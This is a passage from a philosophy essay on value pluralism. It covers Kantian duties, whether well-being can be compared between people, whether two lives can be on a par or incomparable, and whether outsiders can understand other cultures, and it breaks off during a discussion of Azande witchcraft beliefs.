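Kant's theory is less strict about the promotion than his reputation suggests. It forbids all false promises, so Denise can't promise her mother she will visit every Sunday if she plans to work instead. The duty to help others is looser. Kant later wrote that people must make the happiness of others one of their aims, but that nobody can say exactly how much of their own welfare they must give up for it. He thought a rule of sacrificing one's own true needs for others would contradict itself if everyone followed it. He also mocked people who treat the choice between beer and wine as a moral question.

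Wolf notes that Kant also describes virtue as an unattainable ideal that people must constantly try to approach. On this harsher reading, duty might leave little time for anything else. A utilitarian who must always do the most good has even less freedom. Wolf thinks the happiness Karl could add by leading a fuller life is tiny compared with what he could add by caring for the sick and starving. On that view, all four colleagues should probably be doing something else. Scheffler's permission and the looser reading of Kant would both give them back some freedom.

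On this looser reading, the four people can first rule out every option that wrongs somebody, then weigh comfort, appetite and status among those that remain. Suppose each parent needs a weekly lift to the clinic and a daily visit. Karl refuses the post and does both himself. Helen also refuses it, but books a hospital taxi, pays a neighbour to visit, and phones in the evening. Frank accepts and spends part of his pay rise on a carer his mother likes. Denise accepts after agreeing to alternate weeks with her brother.

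All four have met their obligations, though they weigh their values very differently. If Denise had no brother and couldn't afford a carer, she might have to refuse the post, and a weighting that favoured accepting it would be mistaken, however much she wanted the title. Karl does more for his father than he has to. He can weigh those extra hours against his own rest however he likes, and Helen has no obligation to match him.

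## Can two people's well-being be measured on one scale?

Even when no duty prevents Denise from taking the post, her choice affects her mother. Scheffler's rule for such choices requires measuring both women's losses in the same unit.

Many economists and some philosophers hold that people's lives go better the more they get what they prefer. This preference-satisfaction theory seems well suited to people with different values, because it accepts each person's own ranking of outcomes. But it gives no obvious way to compare one person's well-being with another's.

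Suppose the firm can afford either a quiet room (X) or a later start to the day (Y). Anna prefers X and Ben prefers Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.9** |
| Ben, with his numbers multiplied by ten | 0 | 5 |
| **New total** | **1** | **5.4** |

Economists derive such numbers, called utilities, from choices between gambles. Suppose Ben's favourite outcome, working from home, gets 1 and X gets 0. Y gets 0.5 if he has no preference between Y for certain and an even chance of X or working from home. If we multiply his numbers by ten, working from home gets 10, Y gets 5 and X gets 0. An even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 5, so he would make the same choices as before. Yet Y now has the larger total, where X had it before. Any multiplier above 1.2 has this effect, and Ben's preferences give us no basis for choosing one multiplier over another.

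Adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers wouldn't change his preferences either. The same option would still have the larger total, but Ben would look far better off than Anna. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes comparisons of level (who is better off) from comparisons of units (who gains or loses more). Anna's and Ben's separate preferences don't settle either kind of comparison.

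An obvious fix is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. If X and Y are the only outcomes, Anna's scores become 1 and 0, Ben's become 0 and 1, and the totals tie however much either of them has at stake. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Kate, who cares far more than John about the flavour of her ice cream. Including every conceivable outcome makes the rule more believable, but it still assumes that the gap between the best and worst lives is the same size for everyone. Like centring survey scores, this hides whether one person cares more about everything than another. Other rules would equalise something else, such as the average and spread of each person's utilities, and it is hard to say why any one of them should be correct.

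### Robbins's doubt

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons between people's well-being were purely normative and had no scientific content. On his view, no observation could confirm that Ben would gain more from Y than Anna would from X. But he did not doubt that people should make such comparisons. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that Robbins thought normative analysis had an important role in economics.

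But some comparisons seem too obvious to doubt. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato imagines Zara, who is healthy and safe along with her family and friends, and Juan, who is in a concentration camp with his. Zara is better off on any ordinary understanding. Greaves and Lederman add a comparison of units, in which someone who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net loses far less well-being than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from it.

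Some economists have tried to avoid comparing people's well-being by asking whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Greaves and Lederman reply that this test amounts to assuming an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, however rich they are. That assumption is itself a comparison of people's well-being, and a very implausible one.

Sen himself proposed accepting rough comparisons. Suppose Y would let Ben sleep properly for the first time in years, while X would spare Anna some mild irritation. We might then be confident that Ben's multiplier is between 2 and 20, but unable to narrow it down further. Every number in that range is above 1.2, so Y has the higher total whichever number is right. If the range were 0.5 to 3, we couldn't tell which option had the higher total.

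Pivato also points out that people compare different versions of themselves, as when someone saves money because it will do them more good in old age. This is weaker evidence against Robbins, because Anna may remember being a student but has no memory of being Ben. A determined sceptic could also doubt her memories of being a student.

The clear cases make it hard to deny that some comparisons are true, but they don't show that the comparisons are based on preferences. We base our judgment that Juan is worse off on his hunger and fear, without asking how he would choose between gambles.

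### Preferring to be someone else

John Harsanyi, an economist who began writing on the subject in 1953, thought that preferences could supply a common scale if people had preferences about more things. Greaves and Lederman illustrate his idea with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Harsanyi's method goes roughly as follows:

1. Describe each possible situation together with the person in it, tastes included. One such description is "being Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating meat". Another is "being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish".
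2. Ask someone to rank these descriptions. A preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another is an extended preference.
3. Ask the same person to choose between gambles on the descriptions, such as an even chance of being either diner. The answers give utilities for all of them on a single scale.
4. If everyone has the same extended preferences, treat the shared scale as the measure of well-being.

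*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) quotes a passage in which Harsanyi calls the mental exercise in step 2 "imaginative empathy". The person doing it must imagine having Laurence's upbringing and tastes as well as his plate of fish. Harsanyi used the method to argue for utilitarianism, in an argument where an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone in society.

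Greaves and Lederman argue that it can make sense for Makena to prefer being Laurence, even though she couldn't possibly be him. They use an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume, so his delusion is about who he himself is. If we can make sense of beliefs like this, we can make sense of preferences like Makena's. Unlike Heimson, she needn't be confused about who she is, because people often prefer things that they know aren't so.

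Step 4 is the weak point. Karl would probably rather be himself, looking after his father, than be Denise with her title and her love of titles. Denise would probably rather be herself than Karl. Harsanyi thought that such disagreements came from incomplete descriptions. He argued that something, such as genes or upbringing, must have caused Karl's and Denise's preferences to differ, and that if the descriptions included those causes, everyone with full information would rank the expanded descriptions in the same way.

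### Causes and objects

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks this argument rests on a confusion. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993), he uses an example about comfort and excitement. Suppose a woman cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she gets older, so that her preferences at age t fit the formula

U = (t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement).

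Multiplying the formula by 100/t gives another:

V = log(comfort) + (100/t − 1) × log(excitement).

At any given age, U and V describe the same preferences because one is a positive multiple of the other, as with Ben's two sets of numbers. But suppose she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, with logarithms to base 10.

| | Age 20 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| V | 6 | 3 |

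U rises with age and V falls, so we can't use either to determine whether she likes getting older. Her age causes her preferences between comfort and excitement, but the formulas contain no information about her preferences between ages.

Harsanyi's argument needs a similar formula, with upbringing and other causes in place of age. The same formula covers everyone, but it ranks lives differently for each set of causes, so it doesn't describe a ranking that everyone shares. Broome says he prefers his own life as an academic to a financial adviser's, even if he would have the adviser's tastes as well as income. He knows what made him value knowledge, and he still values it. Karl can likewise admit that Denise's childhood would have given him a love of titles and still not love them himself.

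Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi's work. If Karl took on all of Denise's characteristics, nothing of Karl would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for him as it is for her. The same must be true of anyone else who imagines taking her place, which seems to mean that everyone should have the same preference. Broome accepts the argument up to this last step, but he thinks one person's life can hardly be better than another's just because a third person would prefer it. This seems right, since Denise's life wouldn't get worse if Karl came to find directors pitiable.

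Broome accepts that well-being can be compared between people. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he argues that we couldn't make these comparisons if preferences were our only source of information about well-being, and he takes this as a reason to think they aren't.

### Karl's opinion of Denise's life

Suppose we try to build a scale from people's extended preferences even though those preferences differ. To fit the preference-satisfaction theory, the scale must agree with Denise about which of her own possible lives is better for her, and with Karl about his. It should also respect any preference that everybody shares. Greaves and Lederman show that these requirements can conflict.

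In one case of the kind they have in mind, Denise's mother is easier to care for than Karl's father, and Karl would get a better division to run than Denise would. Everyone ranks the four possible lives as either Denise or Karl does.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Denise's ranking** | Karl as director | Denise as director | Denise as carer | Karl as carer |
| **Karl's ranking** | Denise as carer | Karl as carer | Karl as director | Denise as director |

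Denise prefers being a director to being a carer, so the scale must put Denise as director above Denise as carer. Everyone puts Denise as carer above Karl as carer. Karl prefers caring, so the scale must put Karl as carer above Karl as director. But everyone puts Karl as director above Denise as director, so Denise's life as director would have to rank above itself, which is impossible on any scale.

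Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this. It requires anyone comparing lives to accept Denise's preferences about her own life and Karl's about his. Karl's ranking breaks the principle, because he would rather be a carer than a director even if he were Denise and had her tastes. He may be fully informed and consistent, so the theory needs a further reason to exclude his ranking. Greaves and Lederman argue that every response to the problem has a serious drawback.

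If we accept Karl's ranking, the scale may have to override Denise's or Karl's preferences about their own lives. Overriding them would mean giving up the preference-based theory of well-being that the scale was supposed to save.

We could instead require informed, rational people to respect the facts about well-being, so that if one life is at least as good as another, they must rank it at least as high. Karl would then have to accept Denise's judgement about her own life. But whenever two rational people ranked Denise's life and Karl's in opposite orders, neither life could be better than the other, nor could they be equally good. Among millions of people, some would disagree about almost any pair of lives. If even one rational person thought education a curse, a life with more education could not count as better than an otherwise identical life with less.

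A stricter requirement is that rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly, so that all rational people agree. But then what Karl would prefer if he were rational would depend on what everyone else would prefer, including strangers he cares nothing about. The theory also becomes circular, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, then defining rational people as those whose mathematical beliefs are true.

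They admit that this last position is consistent. But anyone who holds it has largely given up the theory's main attraction, which was to explain well-being by starting from what people actually want.

### One person's veto

Another problem is how to combine different people's extended preferences into one ranking. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, has proposed that one life is at least as good as another only if everyone ranks it at least as high. This resembles the unanimity rule for the informed versions of Denise, and it has the same weakness. One person who would rather be a Roman slave than Queen Victoria could stop Victoria from counting as better off.

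In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman prove that the difficulty isn't confined to Adler's rule. Their theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's famous result about combining people's preferences. It assumes that people's rational preferences could vary widely, and applies to any rule that meets these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one life to another, it is better.
- If life A is better than life B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
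- The rule treats people alike, although it may give each person extra say about their own life.
- The ranking of any two lives depends only on how people rank those two.

Any such rule gives every person a veto over a large range of comparisons.

The last condition is probably the best one to drop. A points system, for example, would give each life points according to its position in each person's ranking. But if positions in a ranking can measure well-being, we could use the positions in Anna's and Ben's ordinary rankings and wouldn't need extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman are more hopeful about a rule that picks the overall ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual rankings, counted pair by pair. If 99 people would rather be Victoria and one would rather be the slave, putting Victoria higher creates one disagreement on that pair and putting the slave higher creates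 99, so the one dissenter would no longer have a veto.

This rule uses only the order of people's preferences, so comparing gains and losses would require a more elaborate version. Greaves and Lederman don't know of one that works. Even a successful version would face Broome's objection, because how well off Denise is would depend partly on how many strangers would like to be her.

### Sympathy instead of empathy

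Adler thinks Harsanyi was wrong to rely on empathy. One of his two reasons is that some facts about a person may be impossible for anyone else to take on. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports Adler's example of an observer born in 1980 who has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. If being born in 1980 is essential to who she is, she can't imagine herself living either life. Greaves and Lederman's reply about Heimson makes this objection less worrying than it looks.

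Adler's other reason is more convincing. People can have extended preferences that have nothing to do with well-being. In a society of five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000, a strictly impartial observer might not care whether she was the richest or the poorest, since the society would be the same either way. But the poorest person would still be worse off than the richest, other things being equal.

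So Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning concern for the person whose life it is. Helen asks what she would want for Karl if she cared about him for his own sake, which doesn't require her to imagine being him. She can take his preferences into account without treating them as decisive, so she might want him to get more rest than he wants. Adler expects sympathetic observers to disagree, and he builds comparisons from many of them.

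This gets rid of the indifferent observer, because nobody who cared about the poorest person would be indifferent to that person's income. It helps less with comparing two people. Helen can want both Karl and Denise to have good lives without knowing which of them is better off. To compare them, Adler relies on her judgement about their well-being. Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement is a belief, not a preference, so comparisons would no longer rest on preferences alone. Gandjour adds that the method still can't compare the strength of different people's preferences, which we would need to do to choose between X and Y.

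Adler's proposal may well describe how sensible people make these comparisons. But if Helen has to judge who is better off, she needs some idea of what makes a life good.

### Scales that assume an account of the good

A hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists in pleasure and freedom from pain, has such an idea. Anna's and Ben's pleasure would be difficult to measure, but there is something to measure, and similar brain states might be evidence of similar pleasures. If the later start would give Ben more pleasure than the quiet room would give Anna, he would gain more from it, and multiplying his utilities by ten would not change that.

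A scale that measures only pleasure leaves out everything else people value. Scanlon's man with false friends would score as highly as someone equally happy with real ones. In Pivato's example, a contented slave might score higher than a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. Many people would conclude that pleasure is the wrong thing to measure.

An objective-list theorist holds that several things, which might include health, understanding, accomplishment and close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If Zara does better than Juan on every item, she is better off, and the theorist doesn't need to weigh the items. But suppose Denise has accomplished more, Karl has closer relationships, and they disagree about how much each of these matters. To place them on one scale, the theorist again has to choose weights, deciding how much accomplishment makes up for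 weaker relationships. Pivato asks why the same weights should apply to people with wildly different goals. Neither Denise nor Karl has much reason to accept a scale that uses the other's weights.

Greaves and Lederman mention another possibility, that some people's desires are stronger than others' as a basic fact. We do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If such facts exist, they could provide a common unit without an agreed list of goods. But few philosophers have explored the idea, and someone would still have to explain how to tell a strong desire from one that is only expressed forcefully.

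### Better off, but not necessarily right

Suppose these problems were solved, and a scale that everyone accepted put Denise at 70 and Karl at 55. Denise would be better off, but it wouldn't follow that she is right to care so much about status, or that Karl should care less about his father, since the right choice can leave a person worse off.

The same is true of gains and losses. If Ben would gain more from the later start than Anna would from the quiet room, a firm trying to maximize total well-being should choose the later start. That wouldn't make sleep a wiser thing to want than silence. It also wouldn't settle whose claim on the firm is more urgent, because urgency may depend on more than the size of the gain.

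Helen might well score highest of the four colleagues on a scale of satisfied preferences, because quiet evenings are easier to get than a director's post or a healthy father. The others could reasonably envy her, but her score would not be evidence that comfort matters more than duty.

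## What if neither of two lives is better?

Perhaps there is no right answer to how much Denise's accomplishments make up for her weaker relationships. Her life might be neither better than Karl's, nor worse, nor equally good.

Joseph Raz gave the standard example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Suppose the law firm then adds $1,000 to its offer. If the two careers had been equally good, law would now be better. But most people who couldn't decide before still couldn't, which suggests that the careers weren't equally good.

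Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small improvement argument. It has three premises:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with an extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with an extra $1,000 isn't better than music.

If premise 1 is true, equality is the only ordinary relation that could hold between law and music. Premises 2 and 3 rule out equality, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. All three premises must compare the options in the same respect, here, how good each is as a career. Few people would deny that extra pay makes a career slightly better, so critics mostly ask how anyone could know that premise 1 is true.

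### Is there a hidden answer?

Perhaps law is better but nobody can tell. The person choosing would then hesitate as Raz describes, and an extra $1,000 wouldn't end it. So the hesitation alone is weak evidence for premise 1.

Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tries a sharp coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She can hardly be wrong about how the drinks taste to her. The example is convincing for drinks, but people can be wrong about careers in many more ways.

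Chang also gives a more abstract version of the argument, which doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It starts with a law career so badly paid that it is worse than a music career, then raises the salary a dollar at a time until law is better. It assumes that with two such different careers, one dollar can never take law from worse than music to better. So at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be exactly equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then take law from worse to better, contradicting the assumption.

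Someone who believes in hidden answers can reject the assumption and hold that law becomes better than music at a salary exact to the cent. That position is consistent, but it is hard to see what would make one figure correct rather than another.

### Incomparable lives

Raz thinks that the two careers are incomparable, which fits his view that reasons often leave a person free to choose.

Raz has another argument, about marriage. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a true companion. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more. In his view, someone who would take the money makes no mistake but isn't capable of that kind of relationship. Chang objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this makes incomparability depend on which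 social conventions a person takes part in. A simpler explanation for the indignation is that the marriage is obviously worth more than the offer. Plenty of devoted spouses also accept a contract abroad because it pays well.

Lives can't be incomparable merely because they contain different kinds of good. A clarinettist who hates playing and can't pay the rent has a worse career than a contented, respected lawyer. Music and law are just as different here as in Raz's example of the two careers. So if the careers in his example are incomparable, that must depend partly on how good each one is.

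### Vague comparisons

John Broome thinks the difficulty comes from the word "better". Many words have borderline cases. If Herbert has a little hair left, it may be neither true nor false that he is bald, and counting the hairs won't settle it. Similarly, at some salaries it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music. Raz, by contrast, thinks it is false that law is better in such cases.

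Broome imagines a line of law careers, from much worse than music to much better, and asks what happens in the middle. He argues that the middle can't contain both careers of the kind Raz describes and borderline cases. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy set out in its 2021 text. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Broome intends this to hold for every comparative, including "taller" and "balder". The idea is that x has some advantage over y, and any advantage is enough. The argument then goes as follows:

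1. Suppose that at some salaries it is false that law is better and false that music is better.
2. This range of salaries surely has a blurred upper edge, so at a slightly higher salary it is neither true nor false that law is better.
3. At that higher salary it is still false that music is better, because law has only improved.
4. By the collapsing principle, it is therefore true that law is better, which contradicts step 2.

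The range of cases in which neither life is better must either have sharp edges or not exist. Sharp edges are hard to believe in, so Broome concludes that there are only borderline cases.

Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and it is easy to construct one. Suppose one person is better travelled than another if they have visited more countries. Karl and Ruth have visited the same countries, except that Karl has also been to a territory that is a borderline case of a country. It is false that Ruth is better travelled, but it is neither true nor false that Karl is, because nothing settles whether the territory counts. The principle implies that Karl is definitely better travelled, so it seems to be wrong. Some philosophers have proposed revised versions, but Broome's argument looks much weaker without the original.

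The vagueness view could still be correct. We already know that language is vague, and a vague "better" would explain why an extra $1,000 doesn't settle the choice, without adding a new relation between lives. Chang answers that people can settle a borderline case arbitrarily. If a theatre offers free tickets to bald men and Herbert is a borderline case, the manager can toss a coin and nobody need feel that a question remains. Tossing a coin wouldn't answer whether law is better than music. But some borderline cases matter a great deal. It can be vague whether a patient is still alive, and no hospital would decide that by tossing a coin. Broome himself thinks that vagueness about value can be important and cover a wide range of cases, so Chang's contrast doesn't rule out his view.

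### Rough equality and parity

James Griffin and Derek Parfit suggest that Raz's two careers may be roughly equal. Parfit imagines judges comparing two poets and a novelist for a literary prize. Suppose the novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet, and the second poet is a little better than the first. It doesn't follow that the second poet is better than the novelist, because comparisons between poets and novelists are imprecise. Parfit says this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", and not the result of vague words or ignorance.

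The phrase "roughly equal" is misleading if it suggests that the two options are nearly the same or that the choice hardly matters, since a person's whole working life depends on whether they choose law or music. Parfit's idea also describes the puzzle more than it explains it. On his account, the extra $1,000 doesn't make law better because the comparison is imprecise, but the main evidence for the imprecision is that the $1,000 doesn't make law better.

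Chang thinks that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither is more creative than the other and they aren't equally creative. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a chain of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small change in a single respect can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the chain, and the next, all the way to Michelangelo.

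This resembles the old paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, so by repeating the step we could prove that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's chain is an argument of this kind. Chang anticipated the objection in her 2002 article, pointing out that not every argument of this form is faulty. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so we can repeat the step forever without error. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things don't seem to be more or less comparable. Henrik Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) raises a further concern about the chain.

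Chang accepts one exception to her argument that seems to deserve more worry than she gives it. Suppose we can't trade one person's well-being against another's, so an outcome is better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If Anna and Ben have 10 and 9 in one outcome and 9 and 10 in another, the outcomes are incomparable. If we then raise Anna's 9 to 10, the second outcome is better, so one small change has made the outcomes comparable. Chang therefore limits her argument to cases where we can balance one respect against another. But a person who thinks that law and music are incomparable will probably deny that we can balance their merits. Talentlessi doesn't help to show that we can, because Mozart may surpass him in every respect.

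Chang cares about the difference between parity and incomparability because she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. Amartya Sen's less demanding rule allows a person to choose any option that isn't worse than another available one. Under that rule, someone may choose either law or music whether the two are on a par or incomparable.

### Switching careers at a loss

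If either choice is justified, a person could make a series of justified choices and end up worse off. Suppose she chooses music over law. Later she is offered a law job slightly worse than the one she turned down, but neither better nor worse than her music career, and she takes it. Then she is offered a music job slightly worse than her original one and takes that too. Finally, she pays a fee to return to her original music career, which is clearly better, so she is back where she started but has lost the fee.

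Nien-hê Hsieh replies that someone who keeps switching doesn't really have a career in either field. Broome suggests that when she chose music over law, she also rejected every worse job in law. She can still change her mind later, but then she has to disown her first choice. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to it. She could also easily prevent the loss without a theory of commitment, by refusing to switch to anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then reject the second offer from a law firm.

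### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value relations* (2008) explains parity through the preferences a person may rationally have. One life is better than another if every permissible preference favours it. Two lives are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

The analysis allows for many other relations too. Someone can prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. Any combination of these four attitudes might be permissible, as long as at least one is, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between A and B. Rabinowicz treats these as logical possibilities and doesn't claim that all of them occur.

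Suppose permissible preferences come from permissible weightings of comfort, appetite, status and duty. A clerk has an easy job, eats well and calls his father on Sundays. A carer has given up her job to nurse her mother. An idler lives on an allowance and visits nobody. The table shows each life's score out of ten for each value and its total under two weightings, where the weights add up to 1.

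| | Comfort | Appetite | Status | Duty | Total, equal weights | Total, duty 0.7 and the rest 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk** | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| **Carer** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.25 | 7.1 |
| **Idler** | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.75 | 2.1 |

The clerk's life ranks above the carer's if the values are weighted equally, and below it if duty is given more weight. If both weightings are permissible, the two lives are on a par.

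No weighting can put the idler above the clerk, because the clerk scores at least as high on everything. They tie only if status gets all the weight. So if every permissible weighting gives some weight to comfort, appetite or duty, the clerk's life is better.

Raz's puzzle can also arise with these lives. If comfort gets a weight of 0.7 and the rest get 0.1 each, the clerk scores 6.8, the idler 5.7 and the carer 3.5. If that weighting is permissible too, the carer's life is on a par with both men's. The clerk's life is better than the idler's, just as the law firm's offer is better with the extra $1,000, but not by enough to make it better than the carer's.

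A stricter view of duty would settle more comparisons. With weights a, b, c and d for comfort, appetite, status and duty, the carer's lead over the clerk is

5d + c − 5a − 4b.

The carer does worst against the clerk when comfort gets all the weight that duty doesn't. Her lead is then 5d − 5(1 − d), or 10d − 5, which is positive whenever d is more than 0.5. So if every permissible weighting gives duty more than half, the carer's life is better than the clerk's. A similar calculation shows that she is always ahead of the idler if duty gets more than a third. If duty must get more than a third but needn't get more than half, the clerk and the carer both rank above the idler, but neither ranks above the other.

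Pluralism therefore allows a partial ranking, even if many weightings are permissible. The tests for mistaken values may rule out some weightings, and each one they exclude could settle another comparison without anyone first having to find the single correct weighting.

It may be vague which weightings are permissible, so Broome could be partly right. Suppose the weighting with duty at 0.7 is clearly permissible, while every weighting that favours the clerk is a borderline case. Then it is false that the clerk's life is better, and neither true nor false that the carer's life is better. The collapsing principle implies that the carer's life is definitely better, which seems as wrong as calling Karl definitely better travelled.

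Rabinowicz's analysis has a problem of its own if preferring a life means judging it to be better. When two lives are on a par, neither is better, so anyone who preferred one would be making a false judgement, which is an odd thing for a rational person to be permitted to do. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) accepts that his original model is open to several objections, and thinks he can avoid them by reinterpreting preference. For instance, Frank might favour the clerk's life more strongly than the carer's without believing that it is better.

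Partial rankings can also help with gambles, though philosophers disagree here. In a puzzle adapted from Caspar Hare, one ticket gives you the clerk's life if a coin lands heads and the carer's if it lands tails, plus a small bonus either way. A second ticket swaps the two lives and has no bonus. However the coin lands, the first ticket's result is only on a par with the second's, since a small bonus doesn't make either life better than the other. But the first ticket has a higher average score on every permissible weighting that gives the bonus some value. Hare thinks you should take the first ticket, and that seems right, because both tickets offer the same two lives at the same odds and only the first adds a bonus.

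This arithmetic assumes that people agree on the scores. The threshold of half the weight on duty, above which the carer beats the clerk, also depends on the scale. If we doubled every duty score and left the others alone, the carer would beat the clerk whenever duty had more than a third of the weight. The clerk would still beat the idler after any such rescaling, because that result requires only that people agree on the order of the two lives in each respect.

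People may disagree even about that. Suppose Frank gives the idler 9 for comfort, because he never has to get up for work, and still gives the clerk 8. If comfort has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others has 0.1, the idler now scores 7.1 and the clerk 6.8. If Frank's score for the idler is as defensible as the original one, we can no longer rank the clerk's life and the idler's either.

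## Can an outsider understand and criticise a way of life?

Frank may score the idler's comfort oddly, but he knows what comfort is and why people want it. Someone looking at an unfamiliar society may not understand what its members value or why. In Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles stops fighting the Trojans because Agamemnon, who leads the Greek army, has taken away his prize, a captive woman named Briseis. In Achilles's world, a warrior's prizes were the public measure of his worth, so losing one in front of the army was a disgrace. A modern reader who doesn't know this might misunderstand his anger and conclude that he puts a trophy above his duty to his friends, who are dying without him.

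Giambattista Vico, who wrote in Naples in the early eighteenth century, thought we could understand past societies from the inside because human beings made them. He read Homer's poems as the work of a harsh, heroic age, and thought gentler ages couldn't produce poetry like it. Later in the century, the German writer J. G. Herder said that every nation has its own centre of happiness, just as every sphere has its own centre of gravity. He objected to grading other peoples by how closely they resembled eighteenth-century Europeans.

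If Vico and Herder are right, an outsider has to learn a way of life before judging its values, but that doesn't mean only members can judge them. A newcomer to chess can learn the rules and then notice a bad move. Ways of life are harder to criticise because they seldom have a single agreed aim like checkmate, but members have that difficulty too. Members also disagree with one another. Surveys have found that the country people live in explains only a small part of the variation in their values, so a nation probably has many centres of happiness.

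Herder described each culture in its own terms, but he also fitted them into one history of progress, which ends in a purified form of Christianity. According to *The Reluctant Pluralism of J. G. Herder* (2000), he did this because he thought nobody could hold a completely pluralistic view of the world.

### Berlin's reply to relativism

Isaiah Berlin, a British philosopher best known for his defence of liberty, made Vico and Herder central to modern discussions of pluralism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he held that we study nature from the outside and culture from the inside. Unlike a chemist, a historian has to draw on what she knows about having motives and feelings to make sense of what people did.

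Berlin denied that his pluralism made him a relativist. He compared relativism to a difference in taste, where one person prefers coffee and another prefers champagne, and there is nothing more to say. In a passage quoted in *Pluralism, Realism and Truth* (1996), he wrote that members of one culture can understand another's values "by the force of imaginative insight". They may find those values unacceptable, but they can still see how someone could live by them and be a full human being.

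The philosopher David Sidorsky, reviewing Berlin in 1992, illustrates this with two ideals that Berlin found in Machiavelli, the civic virtue of ancient Rome and Christian piety. Berlin thinks both contain real values, though no society could fully achieve both and there is no neutral point of view from which to rank them. Sidorsky admits that entering another culture's frame of reference is difficult, but he thinks our partial successes count against relativism.

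Berlin's examples of imaginative insight count against the idea that cultures are sealed off from each other. But a relativist could agree that an outsider can fully understand a Roman senator and still say that the senator's values are true only by Roman standards. To answer the relativist, Berlin also needs his claim that the values are objective. Imaginative insight doesn't establish that claim, because an outsider can also imagine the outlook of a miser, and this doesn't show that the miser's values are objective.

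Berlin also assumes that human values fall within a common range. They are many but not infinite in number, and we can recognise each as something a human being could live for. He imagines people who worship trees. He could understand them if they said the trees were divine or stood for fertility, but not if their only reason was that trees are made of wood.

It is hard to say where the range ends. If it includes every value we can make sense of, its limits depend partly on how long we keep trying to understand people, because another year with the tree-worshippers might show us what wood means to them. If it includes only values that serve basic needs, such as food and company, it may leave out much religion and art. According to the encyclopedia, Berlin also believed that many of the basic concepts through which people see the world change over time, which makes it harder to treat the range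 as fixed. A value can be recognisably human without being good. The wish to dominate other people is terrible but easy to understand, so the range would include it.

An outsider may have firmer ground for criticism when a way of life includes factual claims. Sidorsky thinks cultural and religious outlooks can't avoid making such claims. If priests kill captives because they believe the sun will otherwise go out, a critic can reject that belief without first comparing the priests' values with her own.

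### The oracle and the granary

The Azande of Central Africa became the standard example in this debate because of the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among them in the late 1920s. A Zande who suspected witchcraft after a misfortune might consult an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and asking a question. The answer depended on whether the chicken died. Azande also knew about ordinary causes. If a granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, they would say that termites had eaten the supports. Witchcraft explained why it fell while those particular people were under it.

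Evans-Pritchard noticed an apparent contradiction in Azande beliefs about witchcraft. The Azande believed that sons inherited witchcraft from their fathers, and they regarded a clan as a group of men related through the male line. So if one man was proven to be a witch, every man in his clan should have been one too. The Azande understood this argument but didn't accept its conclusion, and they showed little interest in the problem.

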